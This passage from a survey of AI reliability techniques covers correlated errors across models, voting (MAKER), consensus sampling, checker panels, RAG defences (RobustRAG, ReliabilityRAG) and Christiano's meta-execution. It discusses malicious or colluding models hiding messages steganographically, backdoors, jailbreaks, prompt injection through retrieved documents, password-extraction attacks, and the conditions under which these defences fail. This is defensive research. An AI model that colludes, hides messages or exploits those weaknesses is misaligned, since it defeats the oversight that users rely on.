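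Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 cases, when independent failures would have produced only about 126. On two cases, eight programs failed together. Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot about 180 degrees. One program failed 231 times because of this, and another failed 37 times, always on inputs where the first also failed. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the wrong result in borderline cases because of rounding.

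About half of the faults appeared in two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that compilers and testing may catch the mistakes unique to one program but leave the shared ones. If that is right, a program that has passed more tests may fail less often, but a larger share of its remaining failures will also occur in the other programs.

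The result applies to one small problem, and most of the programmers had little professional experience, though the most experienced one also made several of the common errors. Two programs that fail on the same case can give different wrong outputs, so a vote might still have succeeded on some of the 1,255 cases. Knight and Leveson concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation predicts, not that it is useless. Some proponents of the method disputed the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misdescribing it.

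### Different language models with the same errors

MAKER used copies of a single model, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest mixing models to make the errors less alike. How much this would help depends on how different the models are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions and 349 models on about 12,000.

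Each question in the first set had three wrong options, so two models that both erred would pick the same one a third of the time if they chose at random. They did so 60% of the time. On the second set, the rate was 42%, against 13% for random choice. When two models are both wrong, then, they give the same wrong answer more often than chance would predict, though these figures don't measure how often both are wrong. At step 10,241, by contrast, MAKER benefited because the wrong votes were scattered across different answers.

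Models made more similar errors when they came from the same company or shared an underlying design. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing weaker models with stronger ones may therefore reduce the total number of errors but lose some of the benefit of voting. Kim and colleagues also cite earlier work which found that raising the randomness of a single model's answers, or changing its prompt, did not make the answers much more varied.

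*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) measures how much this similarity reduces the benefit of combining models. GPT-4o and models from the DeepSeek and Llama families had to decide how betting markets on real events should pay out, and each was right about 82% of the time. If they had erred independently, a majority vote would have been right about 91% of the time. But their errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, on a scale where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, and combining the models raised accuracy by only about one percentage point.

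Adding more voters does not remove this problem. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) analyses a committee whose members each approve or reject a proposal. Each member's judgment is partly private and partly the result of an influence that all of them share. A larger committee averages out the private part but leaves the shared part untouched. Let a single member approve a bad proposal with probability q, and let ρ be the correlation between members' underlying judgments. In a very large committee, the majority then approves the bad proposal with probability

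Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) / √ρ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. If q is 10% and ρ is 0.5, the majority is wrong 3.5% of the time, however many members there are. With a correlation of 0.25, the figure is about 0.5%.

A unanimous vote can be even weaker evidence than a single approval. Suppose each member approves 90% of good proposals and 10% of bad ones. One approval is then nine times as likely for a good proposal as for a bad one. If the members judge good proposals independently but always make the same mistakes about bad ones, three members will all approve a good proposal 73% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time. Unanimous approval is then only about seven times as likely for a good proposal. Complete agreement on bad proposals is an extreme case, but it shows why the number of approvals means little unless we know something about how often members make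 the same mistakes.

### How much of a model's error is random

Voting helps most when a model gives different answers to the same question on different attempts. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of the error in current models was of this kind. They usually asked each question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

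Bias is the error in the model's typical answer, and variance comes from attempts that differ from that answer. A model that always picks the same wrong option on a question has bias and no variance, while one that picks a different option each time has mostly variance.

With OpenAI's o4-mini on hard science questions, the team averaged the probabilities from up to 32 attempts. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts, and the bias stayed the same. If 60% of a model's error were variance, for example, averaging ten attempts would cut the total error to 46% of its original size, and no number of attempts could cut it below 40%. MAKER's vote picks a winner instead of averaging, so random errors can disappear much faster, but the vote can't correct the model when its most common answer is wrong.

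Hägele and colleagues found that when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, a larger share of their error was random. This held for science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The finding is encouraging for voting on long tasks, because voting corrects random errors better than systematic ones. In one family of models, the larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions but tended to be more random on the hardest ones, though the latter trend was noisy.

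MAKER turns a long task into a million very easy steps. If the pattern for easy questions holds for these steps, a stronger model would make fewer mistakes on each one, but a larger share of its remaining mistakes would be ones that every copy makes. The evidence for this is indirect, because Hägele and colleagues did not test single moves in a puzzle. But the gpt-4.1-mini errors that Meyerson and colleagues sampled looked mostly random.

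### What the puzzle leaves out

Human designers gave every copy the strategy in its prompt and decided that each step would be one move. Cognizant describes the result as "flawless execution of a known plan". Meyerson and colleagues deliberately separated carrying out a plan from inventing one, and they note that models often suggest the same strategy when not given one. They also acknowledge that a short conventional program can solve the puzzle, but their purpose was to find out how far a chain of language-model calls could go without an error.

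A smaller experiment in the same paper is closer to Christiano's plan than the Hanoi run is, because the agents divide the problem themselves and rely less on a human plan. Some agents propose ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems, others vote on the proposals, and the system repeats this until the pieces are small enough to solve. Agents then vote on the combined answers. Using gpt-4.1-mini with enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. But multiplication is easy to divide, and it is unclear how well the method would work where a poor division of the problem looks as reasonable as a good one.

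Every step in the Hanoi run also had only one right answer, so MAKER could compare answers character by character. That would not work for the plans and essays that Christiano had in mind, where good answers can differ. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another language model could decide which answers mean the same thing. That model would make errors of its own, which could affect every vote it handled.

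The setting was also easier because the disks existed only as text, and MAKER could ask for as many proposed moves as it needed before accepting one. Hägele and colleagues point out that repeated attempts are often impractical for actions in the world, because nobody can restore the earlier situation and try again. A system can still vote on an action before taking it, but if the action has an unexpected effect, all the copies may start the next step with the same wrong description of the world.

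Later theory only partly supports MAKER. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) uses mathematics from error-correcting codes to study when checks between agents can keep errors from building up over many steps, and cites MAKER as a real system with a similar structure. But the theory assumes checks that settle an answer with certainty, whereas MAKER's votes are random samples that can be wrong. It also doesn't cover agents that debate, since their messages can be both persuasive and mistaken, so it would not apply to Christiano's agents, who deliberate before they vote.

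Finally, nobody was trying to make the run fail. A list of disks contains no instructions or arguments, and the hard steps arose by accident. An attacker who could influence the inputs would need to find only one step on which most copies give the same wrong answer. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that narrow tasks and independent calls would make it harder for agents to collude. The experiment did not test this, and copies of one model that shared a harmful aim could all vote for the same bad move without communicating.

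## Consensus sampling: a guarantee when some of the models are unsafe

MAKER could count votes because each step had one short right answer. Two models asked for a long program or a picture of a horse will almost never produce the same thing, so there are no matching answers to count. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) compares probabilities instead. A language model gives a probability to every possible output, including outputs that another model wrote. If several models would produce an output with similar probability, a single malicious model can't have had much influence over it.

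The method targets harms that can't be found by inspecting the output. For example, a model can use steganography to hide a message in an ordinary text or picture, and some methods provably leave no sign in the picture. Security holes can be hidden in long programs in a similar way. But a model that hides a message in a picture gives that picture a much higher probability than an ordinary model would, and a procedure with access to these probabilities can use the difference.

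### Three models and their median

The procedure starts with k models that have all received the same prompt. Of these, s are safe, and the rest may behave in any way, including working together against the user. Nobody has to know which models are safe. The procedure must be able to sample an output from each model and compute the probability that each model assigns to any output. Language models usually allow both, since the probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its successive tokens.

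The risk of a model is the probability that its output falls in some set U of unsafe outputs. The guarantee holds for every possible U, so nobody has to specify U.

Suppose there are three possible answers, a, b and "bad". Models 1 and 2 are safe, and model 3 always gives the bad answer.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average | Median | Median, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
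| b | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| bad | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Picking a model at random and using its answer gives the probabilities in the average column, so the bad answer comes out a third of the time. Taking the median of each row removes the bad answer, because two of the three models give it no probability. The medians add up to 0.8, so the last column shows them rescaled to add up to 1.

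Kalai and colleagues prove that if most of the models are safe, the median's risk is at most the sum of the safe models' risks divided by their overlap. The overlap is the lowest probability that any safe model gives to each output, added up over all outputs. Models 1 and 2 overlap by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. If each had a risk of one in a thousand, the median's risk would be at most 0.002/0.8, or one in four hundred.

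Now suppose each model always gives a different answer: model 1 says a, model 2 says b and model 3 says "bad". Every row has two zeros, so every median is zero, there is nothing to rescale, and consensus sampling refuses to answer. The probabilities no longer distinguish the malicious model from the two safe ones, so a rule that treated all three alike and always answered would give the bad answer a third of the time.

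The system therefore also rejects a brilliant answer that only one model could have produced. Kalai and colleagues accept this limitation because that model may be the malicious one. Their example is a random number generator that the American standards agency NIST adopted when it looked like the most elegant design available. The generator later turned out to contain a backdoor planted by the National Security Agency.

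### The algorithm

Nobody knows an efficient way to draw long outputs from the median distribution. The consensus sampling algorithm uses a related quantity, the average of the s smallest probabilities, and works as follows:

1. Pick one of the k models at random and draw an output y from it.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k models gives to y, and sort these from smallest to largest.
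3. Accept y with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest values divided by the average of all k.
4. If y is rejected, go back to the first step. After R rejections, abstain.

In the example with overlapping models, s is 2. The three models assign answer *a* probabilities of 0, 0.4 and 0.6. The two smallest average 0.2 and all three average 1/3, so the algorithm accepts *a* 60% of the times it is drawn. The same is true of *b*, and the algorithm never accepts the bad answer. Each round has a 2/3 chance of drawing *a* or *b*, and therefore a 40% chance of producing an answer. The algorithm abstains 7.8% of the time if R is 5, and 0.6% if R is 10.

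### The bound on risk

A procedure is R-robust if, for every set U of outputs, its probability q(U) of producing something in U satisfies

q(U) ≤ R × (the average risk of the s models with the lowest risk).

The proof that the algorithm is R-robust starts with the chance that a round draws y, which is the average of all k models' probabilities for y. Multiplying by the acceptance probability cancels that average and leaves the average of the s smallest probabilities, which is the chance that the round returns y. This is at most the average probability that the s safe models give to y, because no s of the models can have a lower average than the s smallest probabilities. Summing over all unsafe outputs shows that one round's risk is at most the average risk of the safe models, so the risk over R rounds is at most R times that average.

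If two safe models each produce something unsafe once in a million answers and R is 10, the whole procedure produces something unsafe at most once in 100,000 answers, even if the third model is malicious. But the bound offers little protection if s is larger than the number of safe models. With three models, two of them malicious, and s set to 2, the two safest models include a malicious one. Their average risk can be one half, so the bound no longer limits the risk once R reaches 2. Setting s to 1 protects the user as long as at least one model is safe, but a malicious model can then force the system to abstain by giving zero probability to everything the others might output.

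Kalai and colleagues also limit how much secret information an answer can carry. The algorithm behaves exactly like a procedure that draws R candidates from the safe models and then lets the adversary output one of them or none. The adversary has R + 1 options, so it can send at most log₂(R + 1) bits per answer. When R is 4, this is about 2.3 bits.

### Abstention as the price

Let Z be the chance that one round produces an answer. The algorithm abstains with probability

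(1 − Z)ᴿ.

If most of the models are safe, Z is at least the safe models' overlap divided by s. For two safe models out of three with an overlap of 0.2, Z is at least 0.1, so the algorithm abstains with probability at most 0.9ᴿ. Bringing the probability of abstaining below 1% takes at most 44 rounds. Even after 44 rounds, the risk is at most ten times the safe models' average risk, rather than 44 times, because it also can't exceed 1/Z times that average, however long the algorithm runs.

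Kalai and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any other way of choosing outputs from the same distributions must either abstain more often or allow a larger multiple of the safe models' risk.

Two harmless models may hardly overlap on long texts, because small differences, such as a preference for a certain kind of punctuation, multiply over hundreds of sentences. If Z is one in a million, the algorithm needs about a million rounds to answer most of the time, and the bound then allows a risk hundreds of thousands of times that of the safe models. Kalai and colleagues hope that good models continue whatever style a text began with, which would slow the loss of overlap, but they cite earlier experiments that found little overlap even between models trained in the same way.

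Overlap is easier to get when the answer is a yes or no, a chemical formula or a person's name. For longer outputs, they suggest using a small model that is unlikely to hide anything to write the answer, with short hints from larger models. They leave most of this to future work.

### Hidden messages in bit strings and pictures

The first of their two experiments used strings of 64 bits. One safe source chose each bit by a fair coin toss, and the other produced ones 52% of the time. An unsafe source fixed up to 16 of the bits to spell a secret. In 20,000 trials for each setting, the algorithm suppressed longer secrets more strongly. A one-bit secret appears in half of random strings anyway, so there is little to suppress. For a 16-bit secret, the formulas imply that the algorithm would fail about once in 30,000 attempts, compared with one in three for choosing a source at random. With five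 rounds, it would abstain about 6% of the time.

The second experiment used Janus-Pro-7B, an open model that generates pictures. One of the three sources was a steganographic version of the model, and the other two were the ordinary model. For each of 30 prompts, the steganographic version hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in its pictures, and the matching decoder recovered the number from all 150 pictures. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round, 23% with two, 10% with three and 0% with four.

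With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%. The test was also easy, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge by calling it a sanity check. The unsafe source gave probability one to its own picture and zero to everything else, which made the picture as conspicuous as possible. The two safe sources were the same model, so they overlapped completely. Using two separately trained image models would have made the test much harder.

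### A version that always answers

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) proposes a successor, Reliable Consensus Sampling, which never abstains. It also aims to resist an attack on the original algorithm, in which malicious models make the algorithm reject good answers by giving those answers very low probabilities.

The new version runs the same R rounds but keeps every rejected candidate and its acceptance probability. If all the rounds fail, it shortlists the candidates that came closest to acceptance, up to s of them. For each one, it adds up the largest k − s probabilities the models gave it, and it returns the candidate with the highest total. The paper claims the risk is at most k times the average risk of the safe models, plus a term that becomes negligible as R grows.

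For small groups this extra term can be large. In the earlier example, models 1 and 2 overlap and neither ever gives the bad answer. With three rounds, the original algorithm abstains 22% of the time and is otherwise right. Where the original would abstain, the new one has to choose from its rejected candidates. No model gives a or b a probability above 0.6, but model 3 gives the bad answer a probability of 1, so the bad answer is chosen whenever it reaches the shortlist. This happens in about 13% of all runs. If each model gives a different answer, more rounds don't help, and the new algorithm returns the bad answer about a third of the time if it breaks ties at random.

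The paper reports that the new method returned answers from safe models far more often. Its experiments, repeated 8,000 times, used probabilities built from the outputs of Qwen models for the safe models, and distorted versions of those probabilities to simulate the unsafe ones. The table also includes the share of requests answered by unsafe models, calculated from the reported figures.

| Outcome | Original algorithm | New algorithm |
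|---|---|---|
| Minority unsafe: answer from a safe model | 20.4% | 82.9% |
| Minority unsafe: answer from an unsafe model | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Minority unsafe: no answer | 71.8% | 0% |
| Unsafe models collude: answer from a safe model | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Unsafe models collude: answer from an unsafe model | 15.6% | 32.1% |
| Unsafe models collude: no answer | 83.0% | 0% |

The new algorithm is clearly more useful, but it passes on about twice as many answers from unsafe models. These answers are not always harmful, and the experiments did not examine their content. Still, anyone who chose consensus sampling because a bad answer is much worse than no answer would have reason to keep the original algorithm.

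### A generator and a panel of checkers

A system can also retry until an answer passes a check instead of abstaining. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, a workshop paper from August 2026, Watts and Sokol have one model generate an answer and n copies of a checker vote on it. If too few approve, the generator writes a new answer, so the added safety requires extra model calls.

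Let b be the share of generated answers that are bad, and let P_b and P_g be the chances that a bad and a good answer win enough votes. The share of accepted answers that are bad is then

b·P_b / (b·P_b + (1 − b)·P_g).

If each checker independently approves a bad answer with probability a, P_b is the binomial probability of at least the required number of approvals from n votes. P_g is the same probability with a replaced by the approval rate for good answers.

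Watts and Sokol tried this on two tasks. In one, a user insisted that GPT-4o-mini's solution to a math problem was wrong, and the model then gave a wrong answer 62 times out of 100. Checkers approved 21% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. In the other, an attack prompt got a GPT-3.5 customer-service bot to reveal a password in 11 of 50 attempts. With six checkers, the share of accepted answers that were wrong fell to 15.6%, at 6.6 times the cost of a single unchecked answer, and password leaks fell to 3.2%. The formula predicted 15.5% and 2.2%. The paper says an answer needs four approvals, but its formula gives these predictions only if three are enough.

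The formula underestimated the leaks because it treats all bad answers as equally easy to spot. Some pass the checks more often than others, and these make up a growing share of what gets through. Watts and Sokol therefore made a second estimate that gives each sampled answer its own approval rate, and it predicted 17.2% and 4.2%. The two estimates differ much more at very low failure rates. Reaching one failure in a trillion on the mathematics task would take 50 times the resources of an unchecked answer according to the simple formula, and 109 times according to the second estimate. Both figures are extrapolated from at most a hundred sampled answers.

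The checkers are independent enough if each makes a fresh random judgment of the answer it sees, even if they all tend to be fooled by the same answers. Watts and Sokol prove that the failure rate can fall exponentially as computation increases, as long as the answer with the highest approval rate is safe. They concede that nobody can fully guarantee this condition when there are too many possible answers to test. If a bad answer has the highest approval rate, a stricter panel will favour it, just as requiring a larger lead in MAKER would favour a wrong answer on a step that most copies got wrong.

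A panel of checkers also has to recognise a bad answer. It would approve a picture with a well-hidden message as readily as a harmless one. Consensus sampling doesn't require judging what the picture contains. However, the panel needs only one safe model, and it doesn't require overlap between models or access to probabilities.

### Reading each document alone

Consensus sampling assumes that only some of the models are unsafe, whereas a related approach assumes that only some of the inputs are. Many systems answer questions using retrieval-augmented generation, in which they retrieve documents, often from the web, and give them all to a language model. A hidden instruction in one document can then determine the whole answer.

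*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG, which has the model read each passage separately and then combines the answers. A corrupted passage can change only the answer based on it. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages for a multiple-choice question and an attacker controls one. If the leading option among the nine clean answers is at least two votes ahead, the attacker can't change the result, whatever the corrupted passage contains. A proof that no attack within a set limit, here one corrupted passage, can succeed on a given question is called a certificate.

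Free-text answers are harder to count, since "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" mean the same thing. One version of RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each answer, keeps those that appear in enough answers, and asks the model to answer the question from these keywords alone. To certify a question, the researchers work out which keywords will be kept under any attack, which can never be kept, and which will be kept only if the attacker votes for them. They then run the model on every set of keywords that could result and record the worst answer. Another version adds up the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible next token across its separate readings.

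With one corrupted passage out of ten, Xiang and colleagues obtained these results for two open models, using 100 questions from each set.

| Questions | Correct without an attack | Certified correct under any attack |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, recent news | 78–81% | 69–71% |
| Short answer, recent news | 61–71% | 31–38% |
| Short answer, general | 53–62% | 26–36% |

The certificates are much weaker for free text than for multiple choice. They describe the worst case, and RobustRAG did better against the attacks the team tried. On the news questions, for example, one model with keyword voting got 72% right under an attack that left the undefended system with 5%. The certified share fell to zero when five of the ten passages were corrupt. The defence took only 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as an undefended system, because ten short readings take less time than ten long ones. Computing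 a certificate requires the correct answer and a set of passages known to be clean, so it can measure performance on a test set but can't guarantee that a live answer is correct.

Some of the same researchers later tried to keep more of the documents' content. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) also gets a separate answer from each document, but then uses a smaller model to test every pair of answers for contradictions. It finds the largest group of documents whose answers don't contradict one another, prefers higher-ranked documents in a tie, and gives that group to the main model to read together. Finding the group takes exponential time in general, but 20 documents have only about a million combinations, which a computer can check in milliseconds.

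If the contradiction test never errs and fewer than half the documents are malicious, the group contains exactly the honest documents. With an imperfect test, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of including a malicious document shrinks exponentially as the number of documents grows, if at most a fifth are malicious and the test's error rates are low enough. In simulations where the test wrongly flagged 5% of honest pairs as contradictory and missed 20% or 40% of real contradictions, the method still worked with about three malicious documents out of ten, or seven out of twenty.

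The proof and the simulations assume that the test's errors on different pairs are independent. An attacker might break this assumption with a document whose answer is vague enough to contradict nothing, and so pass every comparison. Shen and colleagues reply that an attacker who wants a particular false answer has to contradict the honest documents at some point. If a malicious document gets through, the main model reads it alongside the others, without the protection of keyword voting.

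In return, the new method's answers are better. When GPT-4o-mini wrote short biographies from ten documents, the method scored 80 out of 100 without an attack and 79 with a malicious document in last place. RobustRAG's keyword version scored 61 in both cases. The undefended system scored 81 without the attack and 10 with it.

### When all the members are copies of one model

Christiano's plan builds its system from many copies of one model. If the copies receive the same input, they all assign the same probability to any given output. The average of the s smallest probabilities then equals the average of all of them, so consensus sampling accepts the first output it draws. The theorem still holds, but it bounds the group's risk only by a multiple of a single copy's risk, which is no improvement over using one copy.

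When the models are copies of one model with the same input, consensus sampling does not even remove the chance failures that voting can. If the model gives a particular wrong answer 1% of the time, consensus sampling still returns that answer 1% of the time, because every copy assigns it that probability. The method protects against a member whose probabilities differ from those of the rest, and the copies' probabilities are all the same.

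Using different models would make a safe subset possible again, but someone would still have to justify assuming that one exists. Kalai and colleagues point out that an attacker who plants a backdoor, a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, would have to plant the same one in more than k − s models. They are less hopeful about jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training, because some of these work on many models. Models that different groups train in different ways are less likely to fail together, but their outputs also overlap less, so the system abstains more often.

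The guarantee also weakens over a long computation, because it applies to one prompt at a time. Suppose a system makes a million calls, each protected by consensus sampling with R equal to 10, and any unsafe output ruins the result. To keep the total risk below 1% by this bound, the safe models must fail no more than once in a billion calls. The limit on leaked information rises to about 3.5 million bits, enough to encode a book. Retrying a call after an abstention has the same effect as adding rounds, so it also increases the allowed risk.

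Separate reading suits copies of one model better. RobustRAG uses a single model throughout, so an attack that works on one copy would work on all of them, yet its certificates still hold because only a few copies see the attack. But at least a few of the other documents must also contain the answer. Xiang and colleagues note that when malicious passages outnumber useful ones, even a person could not answer reliably from them. Web searches often return several pages with the same fact, but in an amplified system that splits a task into different parts, one agent may be the only one to read a particular line of a server log, and then no other agent has the information needed to outvote it.

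## Meta-execution: solving a task that no single agent sees whole

Voting can't protect a piece of the input that only one agent reads. In October 2016, Christiano proposed a method for security amplification called meta-execution, which makes the pieces so small that an attack is hard to fit into any of them.

He measures an agent's security by how difficult it is to find an input on which the agent behaves badly. He admits that "behaves badly" is hard to define, and takes it to mean roughly that the agent fails to do even approximately what people want. As in reliability amplification, the task is to turn an agent, A, into a slower system, A⁺, but here A⁺ must be significantly harder to attack.

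Christiano considers the difficulty of finding a bad input a more meaningful measure than the probability that a random input is bad. Blackmail letters are easy to write, but a random string of letters is almost never one, so an agent could pass a billion random tests and still give in to the first blackmail letter it received. If finding a bad input takes an impossibly long search, neither an attacker nor a training process is likely to come across one.

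Each round of amplification has to multiply the difficulty of finding an attack. Suppose an attack on A takes an hour to find. After six rounds, finding one takes about 114 years if each round makes the search ten times longer, but only seven hours if each round adds an hour. Difficulty has no single scale, and Christiano asks only that some sensible measure of it grow multiplicatively. He also needs a good starting agent, because no arrangement of copies is likely to fix one that often fails on random inputs. He thinks a careful person is good enough, since other people can't reliably exploit one.

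He hopes to remove the weaknesses a model inherits from the person it imitates or tries to please. Rounds of security amplification would alternate with distillation, and each new model would inherit fewer of these weaknesses without necessarily becoming more capable. Such a model might be a safe judge for a very large search, which would otherwise home in on the judge's blind spots. The process can't remove weaknesses that training introduces, and it can't replace supervision during training, because distillation already depends on an overseer who understands what the new model is doing.

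### Adversaries smarter than the defender

Wei Dai, a cryptographer, hoped that AI alignment would not require security against hostile inputs at all. Shortly before the proposal appeared, Christiano told Dai that he would be satisfied with security against any adversary no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. Christiano saw little point in asking for more, since a powerful enough adversary could break the system's physical security instead.

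Dai replied that limiting the adversary in this way did not make the problem easier. He knew of two ways to secure a computer system. Designers can prove that it is secure, but it is hard to see how a proof could use a limit like "no smarter than the best available AI". Or they can search for weaknesses and fix them before the adversary finds them, but an adversary even slightly smarter than the designers will find some they missed.

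Christiano first suggested red teams, systems trained to search for inputs that cause a catastrophe. Dai objected that any red team can find only certain kinds of weakness, and that a human has to teach it what counts as a catastrophe. The red team will miss any catastrophe that the human can't recognise.

Christiano intended security amplification to remove weaknesses that nobody has found. He told Dai that he wanted each round to preserve the property that, with high probability, the system behaves well on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. This covers every attack that is easy to produce, whether or not the defenders have thought of it. Christiano noted that this approach does not rely on the attacker having limited power. But a smarter attacker may easily produce some attacks that the defenders thought were hard, so the difficulty of attacking the system has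 to grow fast enough to leave a wide margin.

### Messages, pointers and budgets

Meta-execution is a version of HCH (the tree of copies consulting copies) in which agents send each other pointers instead of the things they are discussing. A pointer is a label, such as [red], for something stored elsewhere. An agent can pass on [red] or ask a question about it without knowing what it stands for. A message consists of text and pointers to agents or other messages, so a tree of short messages can represent an object of any size.

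The system doesn't ask an agent to make a decision outright. It creates a message along the lines of "what should an agent in state [red] do after receiving input [blue]?" and gives it to a fresh copy of A. At first the agent sees only this message. It can then do four things:

- look at the message that a pointer leads to;
- spawn a new agent and receive a pointer to it;
- ask an agent a question, which may contain pointers, and see the reply;
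- reply to whoever asked it a question, which ends its own work.

In meta-execution, data and agents never change after they are created. An agent that sorts a list returns a pointer to a new list, and the old pointer still leads to the unsorted one. Similarly, when agent A answers a question, the system keeps A as it was and creates a copy, A′, that remembers the exchange. The questioner can ask either one its next question.

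Christiano chose this rule because agents that could alter shared data would need conventions about who may alter what, and he would have to build those conventions into them from the start. When no agent can alter shared data, each one only has to answer the question in front of it accurately and helpfully. Programmers call this style functional programming, and Christiano compares the scheme to the language Lisp.

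A budget keeps the tree finite. The first agent might start with a billion operations. Each look and each question uses one, and an agent that asks a question must also give part of its remaining budget to the agent that answers. The answering agent can return what it doesn't use. An agent with nothing left has to reply at once, though it may reply with a request for more.

The final reply is also a message that may contain pointers, and the system has to turn it into text without any agent reading all of it. The system asks for the first character, then for the string without that character, and so on. To identify a character, it asks for the character's numerical code, which it works out through yes-or-no questions such as whether the number is zero and whether it is even. If an agent replies with anything other than "yes" or "no", the system can ask again.

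### One question, step by step

Suppose someone wants to know which left first, the 9:40 train to Leeds or the 10:15 train to York. The system might store the question like this:

- [red]: "Which of [blue] and [green] left first?"
- [blue]: "the train to [grey] that left at [pink]"
- [green]: "the train to [brown] that left at [gold]"

The other four pointers lead to the names of the cities and the times. Agent 1 looks at [red], asks agents 2, 3 and 4 one question each, then replies.

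| Agent | Question it receives | What it looks at | Its reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the answer to [red]? | "Which of [blue] and [green] left first?" | [blue] |
| 2 | When did [blue] leave? | "the train to [grey] that left at [pink]" | [pink] |
| 3 | When did [green] leave? | "the train to [brown] that left at [gold]" | [gold] |
| 4 | Is [pink] earlier than [gold]? | "9:40" and "10:15" | yes |

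Agents 2 and 3 find the pointer that leads to a time, but they don't follow it. Agent 4 compares two times without knowing that they belong to trains. The work takes five looks and three questions, for a total of eight operations.

Another agent then decides that the destination, [grey], is enough to identify the train, and the system spells out the destination. The code for the letter L is 76. The system can ask whether the number is even, then ask for half of it, rounded down, and repeat until it reaches zero. The numbers are 76, 38, 19, 9, 4, 2 and 1, so the answers are yes, yes, no, no, yes, yes, no, a sequence that only 76 produces.

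Suppose an attacker replaces "Leeds" with a long message that would persuade any reader to sabotage the system. None of the four agents in the table would read it, and the agents that spell out the answer would each see only one character, so the system would print the message but would not act on it.

The example begins with a question that somebody has already divided sensibly. A real message arrives as a string of characters, and the agents have to work out where the phrases begin and how they fit together. They write messages to one another while doing this, so most of what an agent reads combines the attacker's input with other agents' work. Those agents try not to write anything they couldn't safely read themselves. Christiano hopes that an attacker will have to do extra work to overcome these efforts. He considers how this might happen for three imaginary weaknesses, but warns that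 his reasoning is informal.

### A phrase that makes the agent fail

Suppose A fails badly whenever it reads the words "not playing solitaire", and nobody knows this. Christiano makes the problem harder by supposing that even thinking of the phrase triggers the failure. An agent that sees "not playing so" might guess the ending and fail before reading the rest.

A capable enough system might discover the phrase and learn to avoid it, but Christiano does not accept this as a solution. A weak system needs protection before it can find its own weaknesses, and a smarter adversary may know of weaknesses that the system never finds.

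In meta-execution, an agent receives a pointer to the list of characters and has it divided into words. Each word is read by its own agent, which can answer questions about it. Other agents try different ways to cut the sentence in two, ask what each part might mean, and ask which pairs of meanings fit together. For the dangerous phrase, they might produce a claim that someone does not have property [red], where [red] points to "is currently performing action [blue]". One agent knows that [blue] has to do with a card game, but no agent has put the three words together.

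The agents still have to write many messages of their own, and an attacker could try to lead one of them into writing the phrase. The agents don't know which words to avoid, so they vary their wording at random. The attacker then has to create a situation in which they are still likely to write one particular, unusual phrase. Christiano thinks this is probably quite a bit harder than sending the phrase directly.

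Random wording is not enough in a long computation. If each message has a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing the phrase, it will almost certainly appear somewhere in 10,000 messages. Christiano would leave the remaining risk to reliability amplification. If three independent copies carry out each step and the voting is perfect, the failure rate per step falls to about three in a million, and the whole computation fails about 3% of the time. A second layer of voting reduces the computation's failure rate to less than one in a million. But in Christiano's scheme the copies deliberate before they vote, and a copy that has encountered the phrase could pass it to the other two.

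Reading a thousand-word letter one word at a time would also be very slow. Christiano proposes repeating the construction, so that each agent in a group is itself a group. The outer group divides the letter into sentences and passes each whole sentence to an inner group, which divides it into words. Agents can take more care with smaller tasks.

The argument covers only unusual phrases. If a phrase as common as "one more" made A fail, Christiano would conclude that A was not secure enough to begin with. He also doesn't estimate how much harder the attacker's task becomes, so it is unclear whether the difficulty would multiply from round to round, as security amplification requires.

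### An argument that convinces when it shouldn't

Reading words separately gives no protection against a misleading argument, because some agent must eventually judge whether the argument is sound. Christiano expects human arguments, on the whole, to make a good starting agent better informed. He worries that arguments from something much more intelligent might convince the agent of almost anything.

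Meta-execution would have to judge such an argument without showing any agent the whole argument. An agent might see only that a conclusion, [x], is supposed to follow from premises [a] and [b], and would decide how to check that step before opening any of the pointers. For example, it could ask one agent to look for a case in which [a] and [b] are true but [x] is false, and another to judge whether that case is possible.

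Christiano trusts his own careful judgment. If he learned that he was going to hear an argument from a certain source, evaluate it correctly and come to believe X, he would accept X at once. He therefore considers an argument unreasonably convincing if it convinces him but he would not think it should have if he fully understood how it did so. An agent can roughly apply this test by reviewing a list of the steps in its evaluation, with their content hidden behind pointers.

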